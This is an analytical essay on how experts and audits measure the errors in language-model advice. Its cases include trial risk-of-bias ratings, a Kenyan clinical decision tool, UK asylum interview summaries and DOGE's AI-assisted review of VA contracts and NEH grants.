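Misjudgement is possible even with a complete list of questions. Medical researchers use a form called RoB 2 to judge whether flaws in a trial could have distorted its result. It comes from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. The form asks several detailed questions about each of five areas, called domains. Rules turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each domain, and the worst domain usually determines the overall rating.

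In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, assess 40 trials. They compared its ratings with the ratings three experienced reviewers had agreed on. They also applied the form's rules to the model's answers and compared the results, and checked how often the published Cochrane reviews agreed with the same three reviewers.

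| Domain | Model's rating | Rules applied to model's answers | Cochrane reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Departures from treatment, effect of being assigned to it | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| Departures from treatment, effect of following it | 55% | 95% | 95% |
| Missing data | 84% | 84% | 85% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 76% | 85% | 68% |
| Choice of reported result | 94% | 94% | 78% |

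The model answered the detailed questions correctly 83% of the time on average, but it sometimes combined its answers badly. In the third row, combining them with the rules instead raised agreement from 55% to 95%. This strongly supports using ordinary software for the final step, as the car-buying trial also suggested.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks because the reviewers rated 19 of those 20 trials as high risk, so a program that always answered "high" would have scored the same. For the overall rating of the same trials, that program would have scored 100%, against 90% for the rules applied to the model's answers. A test needs enough trials at each risk level for its accuracy figure to be informative.

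One trial report stated that a psychologist had produced the random list with Excel's RAND function. The model quoted this sentence but then answered that there was no information on how the list was made. In other trials, it miscounted how many people had started or finished, and the resulting wrong percentages led to wrong answers on later questions. It also confused outcomes that patients reported with outcomes that an assessor measured.

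A reviewer who read the quoted sentence about Excel beside the answer would have caught that error in seconds. The miscounts would have taken longer to catch, because the reviewer would have had to find the numbers and redo the calculation.

The reference ratings are uncertain too. On measurement of the outcome, the model agreed with the three reviewers more often than the published reviews did. Much of the disagreement between the reviewers and the published reviews concerned trials in which patients knew which treatment they had received but the assessors did not. The three reviewers treated patients' own reports as open to bias, while some Cochrane reviews did not. A model may therefore be marked wrong on such a trial only because it followed the other convention.

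### Newer results on the same task

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from spring 2025 with published ratings of 200 trials. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was between 0.27 and 0.39 on the older version of the risk-of-bias form, RoB 1, and between 0.06 and 0.13 on RoB 2. Trained people typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 on RoB 2, so experts cannot reliably reproduce the standard either. The models also raised concerns too often, which wastes reviewers' time but is safer than missing a flawed trial.

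*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* reported better results with three models. For randomisation and choice of reported result, the models correctly judged whether there was a risk about 93% to 98% of the time. They were much less accurate at judging how serious the risk was, which matters when a decision depends on a cut-off.

Newer models are good at following the form, but small inconsistencies accumulate over a full assessment. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, checked whether ten models' ratings followed from their own answers. In 98.9% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged whether a conditional question applied. Its rating for a domain matched the one implied by its answers 87.6% of the time, but only 45.1% of its full assessments were consistent throughout.

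Most of this drop comes from combining five domains. If each domain is consistent 87.6% of the time and the errors are independent, all five will be consistent in about 52% of assessments (0.876⁵). A decision with many criteria therefore needs a very low error rate on each. A consistent rating can still be wrong, because a model can reason correctly from a wrong answer, but applying the form's rules automatically also improved accuracy here, by 2% to 24% depending on the model.

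In a separate test on RoB 1, the models often gave the right rating without quoting the right evidence. These cases made up 32% to 48% of all ratings, but the figure depends heavily on how closely the quotation had to match the experts' choice. For Gemini 3 Flash, it fell from 46.5% with a strict match to 3.1% with a very loose one. More worryingly, even when the models quoted the right passage, they gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases, and that share changed little with the strictness of the match.

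Further training and human review both improve accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, trained a small model on 4,321 earlier RoB 1 ratings. Two clinicians each used it on 161 new ones, choosing the passages for the model to read and checking its ratings. The model alone was right about 74% of the time, not far above the 68% it would have scored by always answering "low risk". After the clinicians' checks, accuracy rose to 82.0% for one and 84.5% for the other.

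Neither clinician changed a right rating to a wrong one. But one corrected only 13 of 42 errors and the other only 18 of 43, even though both could see the model's quotation and explanation.

### What the list leaves out

A test can score only the points on its reference list. If the city checked its clinic table against a list of cost, travel time and staffing, the table would get full marks despite leaving out flood risk.

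NOHARM has the same limit. Eight language models proposed its actions, and physicians then merged, checked and rated them. The team describes no step for adding an action that all eight models had missed. If the models all missed the same needed action, the measured omission rate would be too low for every system, and newer models trained in similar ways might well miss it too.

The scoring can also miss harmful advice. Precision counts only recommendations that match an action on the list, so a dangerous recommendation that none of the eight models proposed doesn't lower a plan's precision. This gap and the strict scoring of implied actions may both make omissions' share of severe errors look larger than it is. Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so the figure of over 80% is best read as showing that omissions make up most severe errors on this list.

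The gaps in NOHARM's list are probably small, because the eight models produced a median of 179 suggestions per case before merging. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) studied lists that models wrote from documents and found that a large pool of candidate points covered most of an expert list. Looking at the documents from different angles helped more than generating more points. The main losses came when a model cut the pool to a short list. NOHARM mostly merged duplicates, which is safer than picking a top ten, though merging can still hide a small but important difference.

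Other tests of lists written by models have had worse results. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method recovered only 53.8% of the criteria that people had written, even though it started from broad categories chosen by people. In one example, the user asked for something impossible. The human list required the answer to admit this. The model's list instead checked for particular software libraries, so an answer could score well on it by confidently attempting the task.

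*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such lists, describes a common tendency for models to favour surface features such as format and length over feasibility and safety limits. Giving them more computing time does not solve the problem. Lists written by people are a better standard, but the research on decision objectives showed that they are incomplete too.

One remedy is to look for faults in an answer that satisfies the whole list, because such an answer makes gaps in the list easier to see. *Rubricon* (2026) prompts a model to write this answer and a reviewer to flag what it still lacks. A model then turns the valid points into new criteria, leaving out any that matter only to that way of answering. For the clinic, a reviewer who read a perfect comparison of cost, travel and staffing might then ask about the river.

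Comparing two independent lists can also give a rough estimate of how many items are missing from both, by a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one specialist lists 12 necessary actions and another lists 10, with 8 in common. Together they have named 14. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so about one action is missing from both lists. If only 6 were in common, they would have named 16 out of an estimated 20, and about four would be missing.

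The estimate assumes that finding an action on one list makes it no more likely to appear on the other. Obvious actions that everyone names break this assumption, and so do actions that both sources tend to miss. Both make the lists look more complete than they are. Two lists from similar language models are therefore a poor choice for this calculation, and a nurse or a pharmacist may be a better second source than another doctor from the same department.

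## Expert reviews of records from clinics and public offices

There is no reference list for real patients, so experts judge whether the advice a model gave in a working clinic was sound by reading it alongside the patient's notes. They can spot an omission that no test-writer foresaw, but only if they think of the missing point themselves.

### A second opinion in 16 Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs urgent and primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. In early 2024 the company added a button to its electronic records that sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and returns advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment. The model was not given Kenyan guidelines. Clinicians used the button in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024.

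In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. They read the clinician's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes.

| What the reviewers found | Consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern in the first notes | 547 | 37% |
| Advice fully or mostly in line with local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
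| Fabricated or inaccurate content in the advice | 50 | 3.4% |
| Harmful recommendation in the advice | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful recommendation reflected in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| No change to the notes because of the advice | 917 | 62% |
| Risk in the first notes fully or partly removed | 118 | 8.0% |

The paper's abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all 118 cases. The detailed results show that the advice fully removed it in 67 and partly removed it in 51.

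Some of the advice was very good. A clinician had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with only a runny nose, and the model noticed signs of anaemia in her blood count. But in another case, the model left out a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, which can be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy. Some of the fabricated content came from misread abbreviations. For example, the model expanded "FGC", which the clinic uses for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

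The tool removed or reduced 118 risks and added 67 to the final notes. These counts don't reflect severity, so removing a mild risk counts as much as adding a serious one.

### How harmful advice can match the guidelines

Reviewers judged that 99% of the responses followed local guidelines and 14 did not. Even if all 14 were harmful, at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses followed the guidelines, so a clinic that used guideline agreement as its safety check would have missed them.

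The unit of measurement explains part of this. The 99% includes responses that "mostly" followed the guidelines, while a single bad recommendation made a response count as harmful. If each response contains ten recommendations, each is safe 99.2% of the time, and errors are independent, about 7.7% of responses will contain at least one unsafe recommendation (1 − 0.992¹⁰).

Guidelines also usually start from a diagnosis. In one consultation, a five-year-old had been snoring with a runny nose for a month. The model focused on treating sinusitis and did not consider enlarged adenoids, so its advice could be right for sinusitis but wrong for the child. Among the harmful responses, 37 left out a critical alternative diagnosis and 17 gave an incorrect diagnosis. The most common problem was an inappropriate drug, which appeared in 54.

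The harm figure is uncertain. Reviewers rated 37 responses as major safety concerns, and ten of those ratings came from one reviewer. The researchers audited the major cases and found that many were judgement calls. Most were omissions, in which the model endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down, so the study's label, "actively harmful", describes them poorly. Omissions also made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, though its cases and scoring were quite different.

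### Which advice the clinicians followed

Agweyu and colleagues report that 58% of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes, but clinicians followed only 22% of the beneficial ones. The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful recommendations than on beneficial ones.

The 22% figure is slightly too low. It matches 118 divided by the 547 consultations with a safety concern in the first notes, but the model gave helpful guidance in only some of those. In 362 consultations, the model gave helpful guidance and the clinician did not act on it. Adding the 118 successes gives 480 chances to benefit, and clinicians took about 25% of them.

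That is still far below 58%, but the comparison may be unfair. If the model's advice supports a mistake already in the notes, a clinician who ignores the advice leaves the mistake in place, and a reviewer could count the harmful advice as adopted. Helpful advice counts as adopted only if the clinician changes something, and in 62% of consultations the clinician changed nothing. Many clinicians may simply have left their notes alone, so the figures do not show that they preferred bad advice.

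Staff may also have ignored better advice because earlier advice had made them trust the tool less. In a separate study at the same clinics, staff reported losing confidence in the tool when its advice didn't fit local conditions, although such advice was uncommon.

### When the guideline criteria lack a veto

Intensive care patients who struggle to breathe may receive high-flow oxygen through the nose or pressurized air through a mask. If neither works, they may need a ventilator connected through a tube down the windpipe. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to recommend nasal oxygen, a mask or either. They gave it the patient's notes and recent measurements, a summary of the guidelines, and a provisional choice from a separate prediction model.

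Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 of the cases. They judged that 19 recommendations (95%) fitted the guidelines, but overall they agreed with only 13 (65%), so at least six of the seven they rejected fitted the guidelines. Claude's explanation lacked important clinical information in six cases (30%) and contained incorrect statements in three. In two cases, the physicians thought the errors could have led to severe harm or death.

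Some patients had conditions that can make a mask unsafe, such as vomiting blood, confusion or right-sided heart failure. Claude did not recognise these as reasons not to use the mask. Lu and colleagues had deliberately not emphasised these contraindications in the prompt, because a doctor often has to check for them at the bedside and the record may not contain them. They plan for the finished tool to take the doctor through a list of contraindications.

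This division of work is sensible, provided that the doctor sees the list before acting. A contraindication works like a veto in a decision table. If it is missing, Claude can apply every other criterion correctly and still recommend an option that nobody should choose.

Several disagreements between Claude and the physicians were not model errors, because either treatment was acceptable. The physicians also disagreed with one another, and individually they agreed with Claude in 17, 14 and 15 cases.

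Twenty cases are also too few to estimate the agreement rate reliably. With a random sample of that size, 65% agreement would be compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. Lu and colleagues chose these cases to challenge the language model, including some where it disagreed with the prediction model, so the rate for ordinary patients could be quite different.

### Tumour boards depart from guidelines too

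A tumour board is a meeting at which doctors from several specialties agree on a cancer patient's treatment. These specialists sometimes depart from a guideline for good reasons. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations*, compared the recommendations of one such board in Brandenburg, Germany, with those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from 2026. The recommendations were for treatment after surgery in 30 patients with pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer.

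The model had the guideline documents and a structured summary of each case. It answered three times on different days, and its majority answer was used. A surgical oncologist worked out what the German guidelines recommended for each patient. The model and the board each matched those recommendations fully in 21 cases (70%), though not always the same ones.

| | Board matched the guideline | Board deviated |
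|---|---|---|
| Model matched the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| Model deviated | 4 | 5 |

Krollmann and colleagues suggest that the model and the board tended to deviate on the same difficult cases. The table supports this only weakly. If their deviations were unrelated, both would match in about 15 cases and both would deviate in about three. With 30 patients, the difference from these expected counts could easily be due to chance.

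The model's agreement with the guidelines varied more clearly by stage of disease. It matched them for all ten patients with stage I cancer but for neither of the two with stage IV. It matched them for only half of the bowel cancer patients. Guidelines for bowel cancer often allow either chemotherapy or monitoring, so more than one answer can be correct.

The model can agree with the guidelines as often as the board does and still make worse decisions. The board may have skipped chemotherapy because a patient was too frail, while the model may have skipped it because it assessed the risk incorrectly, and both would count as deviations. The study did not assess whether each deviation was justified. A treatment that matches the guidelines may also be wrong for the patient.

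The individual answers varied more than the majority results suggest. Of the 90 answers scored against the German guidelines, 14 had major deviations. Six recommended too much treatment, six too little, and two made no definite recommendation. Two of the 14 did not fully account for a second cancer.

The researchers also tested the cases against European and American guidelines. The model gave fully consistent answers in only 61 of the 90 combinations of patient and guideline. Two doctors asking about the same case on different days could therefore get different advice. A majority vote produces a single answer but hides the disagreement between answers, which would warn doctors that the case needs discussion.

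### Missing facts and unknown outcomes

Reviewers depend on what the clinician wrote down. In one Kenyan consultation, the model wrote that the patient had no signs of dehydration, although the notes did not mention hydration. A reviewer can see that the notes do not support this claim but cannot tell whether the patient was dehydrated. If neither the notes nor the model's output mentions hydration, and the reviewer does not think of it, the review will not count an omission.

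Poor notes were common. The Kenyan panel rated 23% of the first notes as totally inadequate or in need of significant improvement. In Brandenburg, the summaries for 21 of the 30 patients had no information about other illnesses, although such illnesses can affect whether chemotherapy is safe. Members of a tumour board may know about these illnesses from treating the patient, but the model had only the written summary.

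Records are also weak evidence of what happened to patients. In the Kenyan study, follow-up reviews found that the harmful advice had not led to any adverse outcomes, but Penda's own quality team did these reviews, using follow-up records and incident reports. A patient who got worse and went to a different hospital might not appear in either. The study also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients did better with the tool than without it. That requires a controlled trial, and a cluster-randomized trial followed.

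In the San Diego study, Claude recommended nasal oxygen for 205 patients. Of the 188 who received it, 46 (24%) later needed a ventilator, compared with nine of the 17 (53%) who were given a mask instead. Doctors may have chosen the mask for those 17 because they could see something that made the patients more likely to get worse, so these records alone don't show that following Claude's advice reduces the risk.

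After Lu and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and severity, the link between following the nasal recommendation and avoiding a ventilator fell just short of statistical significance, while a similar link with avoiding death or hospice care was barely significant. They treat these results as exploratory.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

Caseworkers at the UK Home Office decide asylum claims partly from interview transcripts, which can be more than 50 pages long. The department has a language model summarise them, and its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots held between May and December 2024. Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker used it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or lacked information. The evaluation gives one figure for both faults, so the share of summaries with omissions could be anything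 up to 9%.

The evaluation does not name the model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tool suspended, identifies the model as GPT-4o.

Decisions were of similar quality with and without the summaries. But specialists had already removed the summaries they found faulty, so the comparison cannot show how a faulty summary affects a decision. Only 26 people answered a survey about the summaries, and six of them (23%) were not fully confident in them. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a statement had to search for the passage.

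The tool went into general use on April 27, 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible stated that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim (Norris, 2026). Specialists now check only a sample of the summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and that 22% failed. Of 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed again.

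The standard has changed since the pilot, so the new failure rate does not prove that the tool has become worse. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's disclosed marking rule. A summary fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency. The form separately scores relevance, meaning whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not make a summary fail.

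An accurate summary could therefore pass even if it left out the claimant's account of being tortured. A careful specialist might still reject it as not useful, but the rule does not require them to. If a missing key fact meant automatic failure, the failure rate would be at least 22%.

The Open Rights Group also objects that 203 summaries are only about 0.3% of the total, based on an estimated 70,000 cases. This does little to undermine the failure rate, because if the sample was random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%, however many summaries there were. The objection is much stronger against relying on the checks as a safeguard, since almost every faulty summary would reach a caseworker without a specialist having seen it.

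Caseworkers seem to report few of the errors. The department set up an inbox for error reports, which received seven in four months, according to Illingworth. If 22% of 70,000 summaries were faulty, about 15,000 summaries had faults. The 70,000 is an estimate of cases, not a count of summaries, but even if there were far fewer summaries, caseworkers reported almost none of the faults. They may have corrected many of them without reporting them.

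The time savings also raise doubt about whether caseworkers read the full transcripts. In the pilot, caseworkers with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. Illingworth argues that summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the transcript. This is slightly overstated, since people can read a long document faster when they already know the outline. But the pilot did not measure how much of each transcript caseworkers read, and the requirement to read everything is not evidence that they did.

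Claimants are the most likely to notice a missing fact. They can correct the interview record, but they do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it has used AI. Showing them the summary would let them point out facts that the interviewer never asked about, which a specialist comparing the summary with the transcript could not know.

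## Case reports from US government contract and grant reviews

The Home Office published an evaluation of its own summaries. Two American reviews from spring 2025 became public through a leak and a lawsuit, which revealed the prompts and some of what officials did with the answers.

The larger review took place at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to more than nine million former service members. An executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran, assigned Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, to help. He started on March 17, 2025, and finished the first version of his tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

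A source gave ProPublica (2025), a non-profit newsroom, the tool's code and the list of contracts it flagged. ProPublica asked half a dozen experts in AI and procurement to examine them, and all of the experts found the tool flawed. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints ProPublica's analysis with the wording of the prompts.

### Two passes over the opening pages

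The software sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. In the first pass, the model extracted basic details, such as the supplier, the service and the total value, and wrote "Not found" for anything missing. In the second pass, it read the same 10,000 characters and decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel.

ProPublica estimates that 10,000 characters is about 2,500 words, but at six characters per word, including the space, it is closer to 1,700. For a 100-page contract with 3,000 characters per page, the model would receive only the first 3%. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. The limit puzzled the experts because OpenAI's models could take inputs more than 50 times as long. Even with a short limit, the software could have sent each contract in several pieces.

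Cutting documents short leaves more regular gaps than a failed search does, since a search may miss a different passage each time. This tool lost everything after the same point in every long contract. The missing text could lead to missed flags as well as wrong ones. The prompt told the model to flag contracts for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but it flagged very few. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the opening pages were unlikely to mention such work.

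### Undefined terms and conflicting rules

The prompt sorted contracts by their distance from the patient. Level 0 was direct care, such as a bedside nurse, and level 1 was "necessary consultants" whose work the VA could not bring in-house. The model was to keep both levels and flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", along with any service that staff could easily take over.

The prompt did not explain how to count the layers or what made a consultant necessary. The model was also supposed to consider whether maintenance prices looked reasonable, but the prompt included no normal prices for comparison.

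Some of the rules conflicted. One list protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment, but another marked "healthcare technology management" for cancellation, which is what hospitals commonly call the upkeep of medical equipment. The prompt also protected many kinds of audit, but the model flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services". In one case, its output also described the work as essential for accurate medical records and billing. Writing the rules as a decision table, as DEX requires, would have made someone choose a single verdict for each combination of conditions.

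Lavingia had added corrections based on earlier mistakes, but in all of them he told the model to flag more. He said a colleague had probably found a previous version not aggressive enough. Developers who correct only missed cancellations are likely to get more mistaken ones.

The contract for ceiling lifts shows how the two passes could fail together. In the first pass, the model wrote "Not found" in every field. In the second, it flagged the contract anyway, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract actually covered the maintenance of lifts that staff use to move patients, and its text describes them as critical safety devices.

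The first pass was right to answer "Not found", but the second pass did not take this into account. The published prompt allowed the answer "N/A" only for changes to existing contracts, so the model had no option for uncertain cases. A simple software rule could have sent any contract with blank fields to a person.

### What the tool missed and what it got wrong

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Its known errors include both coverage gaps and misjudgements.

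| Decision point | What happened | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Terms on later pages | The model never received them | Coverage gap |
| Legal duties | The prompt did not identify the services that federal law requires | Coverage gap |
| Whether staff could do the work | The model had no staffing information but gave a verdict anyway | Coverage gap, then an unsupported claim |
| Contract value | The model listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 | Misjudgement |
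| Connection to patient care | The model treated internet service as too remote from patients | Misjudgement |

Even if the model had read every page, it would still have lacked information about VA staffing. In about a third of cases, it justified the flag by stating that VA employees could do the work. But the VA had a hiring freeze, and the administration wanted to cut around 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 jobs. Neither fact would normally appear in a supplier's contract. Lavingia acknowledged that some of the work might be better left with outside firms.

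The ceiling lifts are hard to place in either category. The model misjudged the sentence about critical safety devices if it was in the first 10,000 characters, but never received it if it came later. The row of "Not found" entries makes the second explanation more likely.

The wrong contract values should have been easy to catch. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts would be worth about $37 billion, and sorting the list by value would have shown the same number repeated. ProPublica traces some of the errors to outdated versions of contracts and others to unrelated numbers on the page. Public databases already held the correct values, so looking them up did not require a language model.

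Lavingia admitted that the tool made mistakes and blamed them on a lack of time and suitable technology. He said VA staff later corrected the wrong values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent".

The models were already outdated and cheap in March 2025. A current model could read far more of each contract and would probably copy the values more accurately. Someone would still have to define "necessary", list the legal duties and provide the staffing plans.

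### From a flag to a cancelled contract

Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the flagged contracts at the top, and that people reviewed every contract before the VA ended it. Kasperowicz told ProPublica that the reviews had several levels and included the career experts responsible for each contract. But many people inside the VA said they could not see who made the final decisions.

Some evidence suggests that an earlier round of reviews was rushed. One employee recalled having only a few hours to justify a service, and an internal email limited the justification to one sentence of at most 255 characters, or roughly 40 words. That left little room to explain what a hospital would lose. But the email predates Lavingia's tool, so it is not evidence of how carefully staff checked his list.

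ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled by June 2025. One was to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), the reporters used public contracting websites to check whether and when the VA had cancelled each flagged contract, then tried to speak to people who knew what it was for.

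The VA began cancelling contracts in February, according to a letter to its inspector general from Richard Blumenthal and Angus King of the Senate Committee on Veterans’ Affairs (2025). It announced 585 cancellations on March 3, two weeks before Lavingia arrived. The cancellations therefore do not prove that the tool caused them, though news reports that mention the tool and the roughly 600 cancellations together can easily give that impression.

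The two dozen matches between flagged and cancelled contracts are weak evidence of a link. The committee's Democratic members counted 655 cancelled contracts. If those were a random selection from the VA's 76,000, they would include about 17 of the 2,000 flagged contracts (2,000 × 655 / 76,000), which is not far below two dozen. But two dozen is only a minimum, and many of the 655 cancellations came before the tool existed, so the real link could be much stronger. Measuring it would require the full list of flags and the date of every cancellation.

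The VA had not given Congress a complete and accurate list by the date of the letter. The senators asked the inspector general to identify every contract on Lavingia's list that the VA had ended and to find out how much say career experts had. They reported that the cancelled contracts included more than 15 for nursing home care and more than 150 related to quality of care, medical oversight and hospital accreditation. These findings are preliminary and come from critics of the administration, but they are hard to reconcile with the VA's assurance that no cancellation would harm care.

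Two later audits covered related matters, but neither shows which of the tool's flags led to cancellations. The VA's inspector general reported in 2026 that the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, according to FedScoop (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has started a series of reports on DOGE's impact. FedScoop describes the first as an audit of contract terminations at the Department of Homeland Security.

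### Humanities grants and a one-line question

A court case gives a much clearer account of a second review. In April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports work in subjects such as history and literature. Scholars' and writers' organisations sued. A federal judge in New York set out the evidence in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

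NEH staff had rated grants as low, medium or high for their connection to DEI and related topics, or as "not applicable". Justin Fox, who worked for DOGE, then looked for more grants to end among those marked "not applicable". He pasted each grant's short description from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to start its answer with yes or no and stay under 120 characters.

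Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. Cavanaugh testified that he thought the spreadsheet descriptions were thorough.

ChatGPT returned "yes" for a whaling museum whose description promised an "inclusive" experience. It also returned "yes" for a scholarly edition of Roman laws, on the grounds that the project would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. Recordings of Boston Pops concerts got the same result, and the stated reason was that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity.

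McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons because it inferred that Fox wanted them. That is possible, but the wording of the question is a simpler explanation, because almost anything about people or culture can relate "at all" to an undefined idea. Many of the ChatGPT explanations that McMahon quotes describe the project fairly accurately before labelling it, so checking them against the spreadsheet would not have exposed the error.

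### A reviewer who could not change the result

Fox added ChatGPT's answers to the lists that went to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that a chatbot had written the answers. He still noticed a problem, and on April 1 he emailed Fox asking DOGE to spare any project whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, though he conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

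McDonald later testified that some of the explanations made no sense. He said that one mischaracterised a grant to digitise old books with movable flaps. McDonald questioned the explanations, so automation bias does not explain this failure. His check does not count as human review, because he lacked the power to change the output.

DOGE staff then drafted the termination letters and put McDonald's name on them. One version told recipients that their grant no longer fitted the agency's "needs and priorities" and that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a museum director who received it could not have known there was a one-line verdict to dispute.

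The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and that Fox had used ChatGPT only to highlight relevant context. It also suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because Fox had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not identify any case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and kept the grant. McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions, but McMahon found that the documents clearly contradicted him.

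On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. The scholarly associations are pursuing a separate appeal over closed NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*.

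McMahon held that ending grants because of their perceived viewpoint was unlawful and would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had labeled every grant correctly.

More accurate answers from ChatGPT would probably not have saved many grants either. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and kept only about 40. McMahon found that 1,057 grants ended because of a DEI label, which leaves about 420 that ended without one. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so the 40 or so kept grants had no label either. DOGE therefore cancelled about 91% of the roughly 460 grants without the label. For most projects, a "no" from ChatGPT would have changed only the stated reason for cancellation.

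### How the records became public

The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, including material on how DOGE had used the chatbot. Without the lawsuit, the grant recipients might never have learned about the question Fox asked.

Records like these let a reader trace an error from the prompt to a spreadsheet and, despite an official's objection, into a letter. They are weak evidence of how often such errors happen, because leaks and lawsuits rarely follow reviews in which a model worked well or bad reviews that nobody discovers.

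The VA evidence has the same weakness on a smaller scale. ProPublica described the most striking flags, and its count of contracts listed at $34 million does not measure the share of all verdicts that were wrong. Even less is known about the contracts that the tool should have flagged but did not. An inspector could estimate the rate of wrong flags by picking 200 flagged contracts at random and having procurement staff read each one in full. The estimate would probably be within about seven percentage points of the true rate.

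## Studies of people working with model advice

Michael McDonald could see that some of ChatGPT's explanations for ending grants made no sense, but he had no power to act on them. Most people who review a model's advice can change or ignore it, and experiments show how well they use that power. They can accept wrong advice, which is called over-reliance, or reject or ignore right advice, which is called under-use.

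### Good advice that physicians left out

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since expanded), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave cases from their benchmark to 101 US physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI tools, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The order of the conditions varied between physicians. The team scored the 606 plans the same way as the models' plans.

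Physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, but even with AI they scored below frontier models alone. Their chats with GPT-5.4 often contained recommendations that specialists had rated as appropriate but that were missing from the final plan.

The physicians also recommended appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had not suggested to them. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the suggestions alone. People can therefore supply some of what a model omits. But the physicians who chatted with GPT-5.4 sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average, so it may have omitted some actions because nobody asked it for a complete plan.

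Nobody wrote the combined plans. Adding every suggestion also adds the bad ones, and a patient may not be able to follow a very long plan. The specialists who rated the actions considered only medical harm, so the score barely reflects cost.

Low use explains part of the gap between physicians and models. Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent GPT-5.4 any messages. Those who used AI scored higher than those who did not, but they may have differed in skill or had easier cases. The team calls this comparison exploratory. Sending more messages was not associated with a higher score.

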